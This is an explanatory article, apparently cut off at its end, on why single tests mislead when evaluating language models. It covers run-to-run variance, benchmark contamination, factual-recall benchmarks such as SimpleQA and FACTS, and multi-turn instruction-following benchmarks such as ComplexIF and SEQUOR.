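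Text that comes before a question can affect the answer more than the question itself. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) put the riddle to Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 times under each of three sets of standing instructions. All three included the STAR method (situation, task, action, result), a scheme for structuring answers in job interviews. With STAR alone, the model was right 20 times out of 20, and then 100 times out of 100 in a further check. When STAR was part of a longer set of instructions from a working product, the model was right 6 times out of 20 with one version and 0 times out of 20 with another.

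The six successes are less impressive than they look, because only two of those replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Five other replies mentioned this but did not recommend driving.

Opper has since repeated the question in two polls that include newer models, both titled *I Want to Wash My Car*. In the open-ended poll, 22 of 35 models answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In the other, which offered two fixed options, 36 of 49 answered "walk". At least ten models gave opposite answers in the two polls, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Three of the five models with perfect scores in Wunderlich's test (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok-4) answered "walk" in one poll or the other.

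These polls are weaker evidence than Wunderlich's experiment. Each model answered only once, and the formats differed. Two supposedly different models in the larger poll gave almost identical explanations, so some answers may not have come from the model named. The polls also predate the models released in autumn 2026. Newer models may well do better, but a pass would now be harder to interpret because the riddle is widely known.

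### A hundred runs of each question

An experiment with one riddle cannot show whether such inconsistency is common. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. They asked every question 100 times in each of four wordings, at temperature zero.

The score depended heavily on what counted as a pass. With the standard wording, GPT-4o was right in at least 51 of the 100 runs on about 47% of the questions, in at least 90 runs on about 36%, and in all 100 on about 30%. On roughly one question in six, the model was right in most runs but not all, so a tester who asked once could have seen either result.

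Meincke and colleagues add that 30% is not significantly better than random guessing, which would score 25%. This comparison is too harsh, because a model that guessed afresh each time would have practically no chance of getting the same question right 100 times in a row. The 25% figure applies only to a model that guesses once per question and then repeats that answer.

Small changes in wording had large effects on single questions. Meincke and colleagues compared prompts that began with "Please" to prompts that began with "I order you". GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Chance would produce a few modest differences among 198 comparisons, but not gaps this large over 100 runs. Across all the questions, the effects nearly cancelled out. Someone who tried both openings on only one question could therefore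 conclude that politeness helps or that it hurts, depending on the question.

By contrast, removing an instruction about the format of the answer mainly made GPT-4o less consistent. The share of questions it got right all 100 times fell by about nine percentage points, while the share it got right most of the time barely changed. Running each question only once cannot distinguish a loss of consistency from a drop in the number of questions the model usually gets right.

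### Variation at temperature zero

Results from Meincke and colleagues show that answers can change at temperature zero, not just their wording. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) tested this directly on eight sets of questions, keeping the inputs, the computing set-up and the seed (the number that starts a computer's random choices) the same. Accuracy still varied, for example over 20 identical runs of a college mathematics test.

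Setting the temperature to zero still reduces variation considerably, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured the remaining variation in whole test scores by running twelve models three times each at that setting. The typical spread between runs was about 4.1 × √(p(1 − p)) percentage points, where p is the share of right answers. That is about 2 points for a model that is right half the time and 0.9 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

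A spread of 2 points between runs can create a false finding. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested whether giving a model a professional profile, such as a scientist's, improves its answers to science questions. In three runs of the same 280 questions, the profile appeared to add 1.8 points, then nothing, then 0.4 points. A researcher who stopped after the first run might have reported that profiles help.

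GPT-5.6 rejects any request that specifies a temperature, according to *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026). So, as with recent Claude models, the only practical way to find out how much an answer varies is to ask the same question repeatedly.

### When a test question becomes famous

Repeating a question does not make it a good test if its answer has become public. In 2024, many chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two Rs, when it has three. The mistake became a popular joke, and many web pages now explain it. A model trained on those pages could answer "three" without being able to count letters in any other word. A tester could avoid this by choosing a less famous word, as Kalai and colleagues did when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK".

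Publicity has begun to weaken the car wash riddle as a test, too. Danilevsky told IBM that it no longer works because it has been on Reddit: "It's been learned." Most models in both Opper polls still answered "walk", which suggests that her claim was premature. But some models had clearly picked up published material about the riddle. In the poll of 35 models, Sonar Pro called the question the "car wash test", explained why other models fail it and cited web pages. In another Opper poll, it again drew on published accounts of the test. A model that searches the web can find the answer the day someone posts it, without new training.

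Claude models did well in the May runs, but they were also the ones that people had tested most with this riddle. Horrocks acknowledges that an outsider cannot tell whether they reasoned better or had been trained on the question. Horrocks deletes each chat after a test so that it cannot influence later ones, but this offers limited protection because the full transcripts are on a public website.

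To check whether a model has merely learned that the answer to the car wash riddle is "drive", a tester can keep the structure of the question and change its content. For example, someone who wants a flat bicycle tyre repaired at a shop 50 metres away has to bring the bicycle, but someone who only wants to ask about the shop's prices does not. Having learned "drive" doesn't help the model with the first case, and it may get the second wrong by insisting on bringing the bicycle.

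## Large collections of short factual questions

A tester who rewrites one riddle still has only a few questions. Researchers who compare models on factual recall use hundreds or thousands, which removes most of the luck from a score. With 4,326 independent questions and a score of about 40%, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.5 percentage points. Adding more questions of the same kind can't fix the remaining problems.

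### Choosing the questions

SimpleQA, a 2024 benchmark of 4,326 questions, was designed to be difficult. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if a second person, working independently, gave the same answer as its writer. The writer also saw replies from four OpenAI models and had to discard any question that all four got right, which would almost certainly have excluded "What is the capital of Australia?" A typical question in the benchmark is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

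A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and the disagreements suggested that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, although it showed the car in two different years. Even a model that knew everything would lose marks on some of these questions, and a benchmark ten times the size with the same share of faults would have the same problem.

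Repetition is another weakness. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 SimpleQA questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and dropping or correcting questions whose sources disagreed. They also dropped about 800 for a reason unrelated to quality: the source websites restrict how AI companies use their content. The smaller benchmark has a margin of error of about 3 points, twice that of the original by the simple formula, but its questions are more varied and its answers more trustworthy.

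In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tried to use questions that more people would want answered than when Motavita was founded. One part of their benchmark, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions about topics that many users had shown interest in, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. "Parametric" refers to knowledge stored in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which developers very probably included in the training data. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed to answer.

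All three benchmarks select for difficulty, so a model that scores 40% may still know nearly all of the facts people commonly ask about. Selection can also put some models at a disadvantage. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o and two other models had got wrong, and GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. Cheng and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem by filtering questions with models they did not rank.

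### Right, wrong and declined

All three benchmarks use a judge model to sort replies into right, wrong and not attempted, which includes "I don't know". Replies that hedge are harder to grade, and the rules for them have changed. In SimpleQA, a reply counts as wrong if it names the right footballer but adds that another may have scored too, because this contradicts the reference answer. In SimpleQA Verified, a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted, so listing guesses earns no credit.

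Numerical answers are also difficult to grade. SimpleQA's judge marked a model wrong for answering that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, when the reference answer was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to such reference answers.

Wei and colleagues combine the results in an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among those attempted. If C is the share of all questions answered correctly and A is the share attempted, this simplifies to

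F = 2C/(1 + A)

Answering one more question raises the F-score on average if the model's chance of being right is more than half its current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains by guessing whenever it is more than 20% sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest deducting points for wrong answers instead.

The choice between these scoring rules can reverse a ranking. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly and declined 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35%. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, Claude would rank higher, with −7.2 to GPT-4o's −22.6.

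FACTS Parametric is an even clearer example. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 mini 16%. But o4-mini answered about 69% incorrectly and GPT-5 mini only about 16%, because GPT-5 mini declined to answer two thirds of the questions. One question could easily fail to reveal this difference, which matters to anyone who relies on the answers.

When Wei and colleagues asked models how sure they were of their answers, the models consistently overstated their confidence. Asking the same question 100 times worked better. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the percentage of times it gave its most common answer was roughly equal to the percentage of those answers that were right. Repeating an answer is therefore some evidence of knowledge, although a model can also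 repeat a mistake.

### A multiple-choice exam as a contrast

MMLU, a widely used older benchmark, has four options per question, so blind guessing scores about 25%. By the standard correction for guessing, a model that scores 70% answers about 60% of the questions without guessing.

Scores can fall much lower on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) wrote 938 open questions about Korean culture for *KoSimpleQA*, and the weakest model they tested got 0.8% of them right. They object to multiple choice partly because a model can succeed by eliminating options, and partly because it usually has to choose one and can't decline to answer. Cheng and colleagues excluded yes/no questions from FACTS Parametric for a similar reason.

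Multiple choice still has a practical advantage, since software can compare the chosen letter with the right one, without a judge model to decide whether a number such as 2,111,532 is close enough to the correct answer.

### What the scores measure

These benchmarks are good for measuring how many difficult facts a model can recall without tools, and how often it declines to answer when it might be wrong. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified with 55.3% of questions right. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led FACTS Parametric with 76.4%, give or take 1.8 points. Google staff created both benchmarks, and a Gemini model graded the second. Cheng and colleagues checked that grading against a panel of judge models from three companies and got the same ranking. Developers have released newer models since then, so these scores are more useful for seeing how models differ than for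 judging the best current ones.

A thousand questions can give a precise score for factual recall, but the score still depends on whose facts they cover. HCX SEED-14B, a model from the Korean company Naver, answered 31.6% of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 15.6% for Llama 3.1-70B, which is five times as large. Ko and colleagues, several of whom work for Naver's cloud division, report that the models' ranking differed substantially from their ranking on the English SimpleQA.

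The ban on tools is also far from everyday use. According to Haas and colleagues, models answer SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly once they can use tools such as web search. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on a separate set of harder questions with a search tool:

| Model | Right from memory | Right with search, on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 64% |
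| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 73% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33 points higher than Claude 4.5 Opus when answering from memory, but 9 points lower with search. The search comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini because Cheng and colleagues dropped some search questions that earlier Gemini models could answer. Still, GPT-5 mini, which recalled very little from memory, also scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when both could search.

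Wei and colleagues left open whether a good score on short answers carries over to long ones, which can contain dozens of claims. Another part of the FACTS benchmark tests long replies based only on a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57% on recall and 36% on this task, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31% and 70%. These results show that a model's scores on two kinds of factual accuracy can differ widely. They don't settle the question about long answers, because staying faithful to a document is different from writing a long reply from memory.

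### Why recall is more than memory

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that turning on a model's thinking considerably improves its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, even though about 90% of the questions ask for a single fact and need no chain of deductions. They used models whose thinking they could switch on or off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% of the questions right with thinking off and about 28% with it on.

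They also gave each model up to 100 attempts at every question and counted how many it got right at least once. Thinking raised this count too, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B. A model that answers without thinking can therefore fail 100 times in a row on a fact it has stored.

Some of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, although the added text contained no information. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit shrank when the filler went beyond about 2,000 tokens.

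The content of a model's thinking also affects its answers. Gemini gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. Gekhman and colleagues collected the related facts that the model had written in its thinking and removed any that gave away the answer. When they gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking off, it recovered most of the improvement that thinking had produced over repeated attempts.

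False facts in a model's thinking can make its final answer less likely to be right. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini's final answer was right 41% of the time when every fact it had written in its thinking was correct, and 26% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

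A factual score therefore depends on both how much information a model has stored and how well the model retrieves it. If one model is tested with thinking on and another with thinking off, a higher score for the first does not show that it knows more. Similarly, one wrong answer to a quick question in a model's fastest mode is not enough reason to dismiss the model.

### Adding an instruction to a knowledge question

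Answers to short factual questions don't show how well a model follows instructions. One way to test this is to add a requirement to a knowledge question. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, did this with multiple-choice questions from five existing benchmarks. Instead of choosing a letter, the model had to change the right answer in a simple way, such as printing it in capitals, spelling it backwards or, if it was a number, adding one. Other instructions asked the model to work with the wrong options, for example by sorting them.

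GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B are now old models, but their results are still useful. On the plain questions, GPT-4o chose the right letter 81% of the time and Llama 83%. With the added instructions, GPT-4o's score fell by 18 to 37 points and Llama's by 39 to 45, depending on the type of instruction. A tester who used only the plain questions would have seen Llama slightly ahead and missed its larger drop.

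Size had a similar effect within the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B scored 75% and 79% on the plain questions, but the added instructions lowered their scores by an average of 39 and 31 points, respectively.

Ignoring instructions explains only part of the decline. A model reads and writes tokens, which often contain several letters, so it may understand that it should spell a word backwards and still make a mistake. The scoring also requires the output to match the expected text almost exactly.

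Errors are harder to excuse when the instruction should not change the answer. For example, if the instruction is to add one to a numerical answer and the answer is a word, the model only has to print the word. The strongest models still lost roughly 10 to 15% on most instructions of this kind, having more trouble with the inapplicable condition than with the question itself.

### Lists of facts in a required format

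*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) scores knowledge and format separately and uses much newer models. The benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of at least three items, drawn from Wikipedia tables. A simple question might ask which films won a certain award between two dates, and a complex one might also ask for the director and year of each. The instructions specify a flat numbered list for simple questions and a list with details under each item for complex ones, but the model has to work out which format each question needs.

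To compute the knowledge score, software pairs each item in the model's list with an item in the reference list, and a judge model decides whether each pair matches. The score falls if the model leaves items out or invents them. The format score is the share of items with the right structure, or zero if the list has fewer than three items.

One question asked which Academy Awards the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* had won. Qwen 3.5 35B named all four and invented a fifth, for a knowledge score of 0.89. Its format score was zero because it added unrequested details under each item. A much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 4B, produced a perfectly formatted list in which every award was wrong.

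Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models, some of them both with and without thinking. The scores below are percentages and come from the first half of 2026:

| Model | Knowledge | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking | 60.7 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, thinking | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 87.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 37.9 | 66.8 |
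| Qwen 3.5 35B | 13.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, thinking | 18.2 | 90.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the third-highest knowledge score but one of the lowest format scores. It added details to nearly every list, so it scored 93% for format on complex questions and 4% on simple ones. Someone who tried it on one complex question would probably have concluded that it follows formatting instructions very well.

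Thinking raised the knowledge score of every model tested with and without it, but its effect on format varied. Format scores rose by 13 to 38 points for all five open-weight models but fell for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe knowledge and format as partly decoupled, though models that know more do tend to format better. Across the 31 models tested without thinking, the correlation between knowledge and format scores is about 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

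The scoring may account for some of this correlation. The knowledge score gives no credit for correct facts outside a readable list, so bad formatting can lower it. Lack of knowledge can also lower the format score. In one example, a model gave two correct entries, invented nothing and used the right structure, but scored zero for format because the instructions required at least three items. A model that knew only two would have had to invent a third to meet that requirement.

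Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also gave some models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Claude Opus 4.6's knowledge score rose from 35% to 85%, so most of its errors came from not recalling the facts. Gemma 4 31B rose from 16% to 81% and overtook GPT-5.4 mini, which had been 11 points ahead without the page. Someone who mainly wants a chatbot to extract facts from documents would have picked the weaker of these two models by relying on their scores from memory.

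Expanding SimpleQA Verified to 4,000 questions would halve its margin of error, but it would still measure only recall and declining to answer. Thinking made Claude Opus 4.6 better at recalling facts but worse at formatting them, and a purely factual benchmark of any size could have detected only the improvement.

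## Tests of instruction following in one message and over several

In KCIF and ListQA, a model could lose marks because it lacked a fact or because it mishandled the instruction. Most tests of instruction following make the first cause less likely by adding constraints to requests that need little special knowledge, such as writing a poem or an advertisement. The grader mainly checks the constraints, so a dull poem passes if it has the right number of lines.

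### Programs and judge models as graders

A program can check constraints on the form of a reply. For example, if the user asks for more than 400 words, the program can count them, and it always gives the same result for the same reply. Researchers use a judge model, usually with a yes-or-no question, for constraints that no simple program can check, such as whether a reply keeps up the persona of a tour guide or suits its audience.

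Programs that check replies can apply an instruction too literally. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reply that should be entirely in capitals but opens with an ordinary sentence such as "Certainly, here is the revised version". The paper uses both a strict score, which counts this reply as a failure, and a loose score, which ignores the first sentence.

A judge model's reliability depends heavily on the question it is given. In *MultiChallenge*, Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) first gave judge models the whole conversation and asked them to evaluate the final reply. The judges agreed with experienced human raters only 36% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% when a person had written a specific question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. To write that question, the person had already done the hardest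 part of the evaluation by noticing that the user had mentioned a nut allergy earlier.

### Twenty-five familiar constraints and 58 new ones

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has about 500 prompts built from 25 types of constraint that a program can check. One type requires the reply to mention a keyword at least a certain number of times. Leading models now score close to the maximum. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, report that some models with only two billion parameters score above 80%.

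A high score could mean that a model follows instructions well or that its developer trained it on these 25 types. To find out, Pyatkin and colleagues created IFBench, which adds 58 new types of constraint to requests from real chatbot users. One requires two statements for every question in the reply. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Narrow training explains only part of the gap, because Pyatkin and colleagues also chose constraints they expected to be difficult.

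Their training experiments are more direct evidence. Training a small model on more of IFEval's constraint types improved its IFEval score but changed its IFBench score much less. IFEval therefore has the same problem as the car wash riddle, since developers can prepare a model for either.

Training on constraints can also make a model's replies worse. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small model on a broader set of constraints, which raised its IFEval score from 82% to 92% and its IFBench score from 29% to 46%. But its score on a separate test of general reply quality fell from about 34 to 21. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, many models write a normal recipe and break the rule, while models with this training tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. A program that checks only for repeated words would give the second kind of reply a higher score.

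### Constraints that have to last

He et al. extended IFEval to conversations with Multi-IF, a benchmark of 4,501 conversations in eight languages. Each conversation has three user turns, and every turn adds an instruction while the earlier ones stay in force. All 14 models tested did worse with each turn. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average score on the first turn, 87.7%, but fell to 70.7% by the third.

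The model that scored higher on the first turn did not always score higher on the third. In English, GPT-4o led o1-preview on the first turn, 87.4% to 85.6%, but o1-preview led by the third, 77.3% to 70.1%.

Multi-IF cannot show why scores fall, because the conversation and the list of constraints grow together. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that performance also declines as more instructions are put in a single message. The number of instructions could therefore account for much of the drop in Multi-IF, even if models have no difficulty keeping track of earlier messages.

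Older models did have some difficulty following instructions spread over a conversation. *MMMT-IF* (2024) scattered instructions through long conversations about images. The people who wrote its reference answers followed 94% of the instructions. Three leading models of the time followed 81% on average at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the instructions at the end of the input raised the models' average by 22.3 points, so *MMMT-IF* attributes part of the problem to the difficulty of finding instructions in a long text.

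MultiChallenge is closer to ordinary use. In one of its 273 conversations, a user planning a children's film festival says at the start that no suggested film may be rated 15 or 18 in the UK. Later the user asks for historical films without repeating the rule. Other conversations require the model to use a detail the user mentioned in passing, return to an earlier version of a document, or stay consistent with its earlier replies.

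In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4% on *MultiChallenge*. The score was low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models had failed. On Scale AI's leaderboard for 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro 69.2%. Comparisons between the two years need some caution because Scale AI changed the judge model and revised the evaluation questions in February 2026.

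Thinking has opposite effects for two models on this leaderboard. GPT-5.1 scores 63% with thinking and 51% in its instant mode, but Claude Opus 4.6 scores 37% with maximum thinking and 56% without. Claude's gap is so large that it may come from a technical problem, although thinking also lowered its format score in ListQA.

### How ComplexIF works

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is a harder test of conversations with several constraints. Programs grade 1,245 of its tasks. Judge models do most of the grading for the other 1,471, which cover matters such as tone, persona and scope.

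To make a program-graded task, Xu and colleagues took a request from an existing benchmark and had a language model remove any formatting requirements. Another model, playing the user, planned a conversation of 4 to 10 user turns on the topic. They then drew one to three constraints from IFBench and had a model add them to the user's messages, the first in the opening message and any others later. A program discarded the task if a number or quoted phrase had changed in the process.

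GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the assistant's side of the conversation. The model being tested receives the conversation up to the last user message and writes only the final reply, which has to satisfy every constraint. If v₁ is 1 when the reply satisfies the first constraint and 0 when it does not, and so on for the others, the score for a task with k constraints is

pass = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

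A single zero makes the whole product zero.

Xu and colleagues also checked that the tasks were possible. They gave the model that had written the assistant's replies up to eight attempts at the final one and kept the task if at least one attempt met every requirement. MultiChallenge used the opposite filter, keeping tasks that models failed.

Eight attempts make the filter fairly easy to pass. A task that the strong model solves one time in ten has a 57% chance of passing (1 − 0.9⁸). The hardest constraint, a longer version of the ten-line poem test, requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. All 31 tasks with this constraint had passed the filter, yet 12 of the 14 models that Xu and colleagues later tested never met the constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 4 of the 31 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2.

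### What the 14 models did

The table gives the percentage of tasks in which a model satisfied every constraint. The first four columns of figures are for the program-graded half.

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | All program-graded tasks | Judge-graded half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3 | 32.4 | 22.8 | 36.2 | 70.9 |
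| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 26.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 55.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 25.1 | 64.5 |

No model led on both the single-message and multi-message tests. In one task, the last word of each sentence of a poem had to become the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the rule throughout. In another task, the standing instructions limited the assistant's knowledge of social media trends to early 2023 and required it to admit this if asked about later ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro confidently described the trends of June 2024.

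The ranking depends on whether thinking is on. Xu and colleagues ran the commercial models with thinking on and nearly all the open-weight models with it off. In a separate experiment, thinking raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, above Claude Opus 4.6's score. It also made the replies about eight times as long, counting the thinking itself.

The ranking also predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the strongest public models of December 2026. It includes no commercial OpenAI model, although Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to build tasks and GPT-5.5 as a judge. ComplexIF therefore can't show how well the best current models follow instructions.

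The choice of judge moved a model's score on the judge-graded half by 5 to 9 points. Grading the same replies, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of tasks on average, GPT-OSS 120B 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. The order of the models hardly changed, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first even when GPT-5.5 was the judge. But Claude Opus 4.6 had also written the tasks in this half, and Xu and colleagues kept only those it had solved, which gave it a different advantage.

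Single verdicts were much less reliable than rankings. Even the two judges with the highest agreement disagreed on about one item in 18. Someone who asks one chatbot to grade a single reply from another should expect the verdict to be wrong sometimes.

### More constraints or a longer conversation

ComplexIF has almost the same number of program-graded tasks at each length from 4 to 10 user turns, so Xu and colleagues could separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of constraints. They found no detectable effect of length. The pass rate rose by 0.53 points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46 and a 95% range of about −0.4 to +1.4, which makes a fall of more than about two points between 4 and 10 turns unlikely. Models also satisfied constraints from the opening message as often as those from just before the final reply.

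Models failed much more often on tasks with more constraints, as the table shows, because those tasks had more ways to fail. The individual constraints did not get harder. Models satisfied between 33% and 40% of them whether a task had one, two or three.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge-graded half, where models satisfied 90.6% of individual requirements and tasks had about seven requirements on average. If failures were independent, a model would pass a seven-requirement task about half the time (0.906⁷ = 0.50). Models actually passed 64.5% of tasks on average, probably because failures tend to cluster in hard tasks. A model that seems very good at following one instruction can therefore fail about a third of ordinary requests that contain several.

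Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found that models followed instructions less accurately as conversations got longer. Their test conversations have 50 user turns and use constraints from real chats, such as a rule that every response must be snarky. A judge model checks every reply. The researchers tested ten open-weight models and one small commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When the user gave one constraint at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first reply and the last. It fell by 38% when the user gave three constraints at the start, and by 63% when the user added constraints one at a time.

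The number of constraints can't explain the first of these falls, because it stayed at one throughout. The obvious explanation is that 50 turns is much longer than 10, and the two results are compatible if models start to lose track only after about ten turns. Another SEQUOR result complicates this explanation. When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even 40 turns into the conversation, then fell again, often faster than at the start. Models can evidently obey a new rule late in a long conversation but have difficulty continuing to obey it.

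Part of the decline may be due to the limit on how much text a model can process at once, called its context window. When a conversation exceeded this limit, Canaverde and colleagues used only the part that fitted, so some models may no longer have received a rule from the opening message. The limit is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite has a very large context window and still lost 40% when constraints accumulated.

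Scoring every reply does not by itself lower the score for the fiftieth. The tests also differ in whose earlier replies the model reads, which may matter more. In SEQUOR, the model continues from its own replies, including any that broke the rule, whereas in ComplexIF it continues from replies by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, which may have followed the rule and set a good example. If models tend to repeat their own mistakes, accuracy would decline in SEQUOR but not in ComplexIF. Researchers could test this directly by running the same 50-turn conversations twice, once with the model's own replies and once with corrected ones.

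The benchmarks also differ in difficulty. ComplexIF's format constraints are so hard that models fail most of them from the start, which leaves less room for scores to decline. On the evidence so far, the number of constraints clearly matters, and length matters in some settings, especially for smaller models in very long conversations.

### Remembering a rule and obeying it

How well a model follows a rule can also depend on what the user writes between the rule and the final reply. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, asked seven models to write research proposals under five to eight fixed constraints. In one condition, the simulated user mostly wrote "Continue". In another, with the same number of turns, the user kept asking for improvements, such as a more novel idea or one more component. Judge models rated adherence to the constraints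 from 0 to 4. The average was 3.77 for a single reply, 3.66 after the neutral conversation and 3.45 after the demanding one.

Kruthof also asked the models to restate the constraints along the way, and they did so almost perfectly. This was an easy memory test because the constraints were still in the text, but it rules out the possibility that the models could no longer find them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, Llama 3.3 70B stretched or broke at least one constraint in 93% of the demanding conversations despite restating them correctly, and GPT-5.4 did so in 8%. A chatbot's ability to restate a rule is therefore weak evidence that it will follow the rule. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, its own figure rose to 42%. In most of the failures, the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it, which helps explain why the judges differed so much.

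Instruction following also includes dropping a rule when the user withdraws it. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in conversations of up to eight turns in which the user added, changed and cancelled rules. The model satisfied 89% of the current rules at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. After changes, it also satisfied 11% of the rules that no longer applied. Training it on rules given in single messages made it follow current rules more often, but also raised the share of outdated rules it satisfied to about 15%. Such training might well improve a model's score on IFEval, which doesn't test whether models drop cancelled rules.

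### Conversations that end after three failures

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark in which a conversation continues until the model has failed three turns in a row. A simulated user switches topics, returns to old ones and revises the requirements. Programs check nine of the 12 groups of constraints, and a judge model checks the other three.

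GPT-5 did best of ten models. Its conversations lasted 19.3 turns on average, of which 14.1 were fully correct, and its longest run of correct replies averaged 8.8. Mistral Large 3's conversations averaged 7.9 turns. GPT-5 satisfied 89% of individual constraints but satisfied all of them in only 73% of its replies, so the effect of combining constraints appears here too.

Jia and colleagues conclude that all the models are bad at recovering from mistakes, because none succeeded on more than 30% of the turns that followed a failure. Their stopping rule exaggerates this weakness, because every conversation ends with three failures in a row, which adds two failed recoveries to the count. A model that failed once, recovered immediately and later failed three times in a row would score only 33%. No conversation can end before the third turn, so the rule may also explain some of the sharp loss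 of conversations around turn 4, which Jia and colleagues attribute to growing complexity.

EvolIF uses only 150 conversations, and 30 would have been enough to identify the three best models in the right order. With 30, however, GPT-5 would have scored 71% instead of 66%, and some models with similar scores would have swapped places.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests newer models on 209 Chinese-language tasks of 12 to 76 turns. GPT-5.5 has the best overall result among 22 model configurations, but the leading model varies across the six kinds of task, which include remembering constraints and holding back an action. Even on a benchmark devoted to instructions in conversation, one overall score can therefore leave out important differences.

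### A quick test built for the purpose

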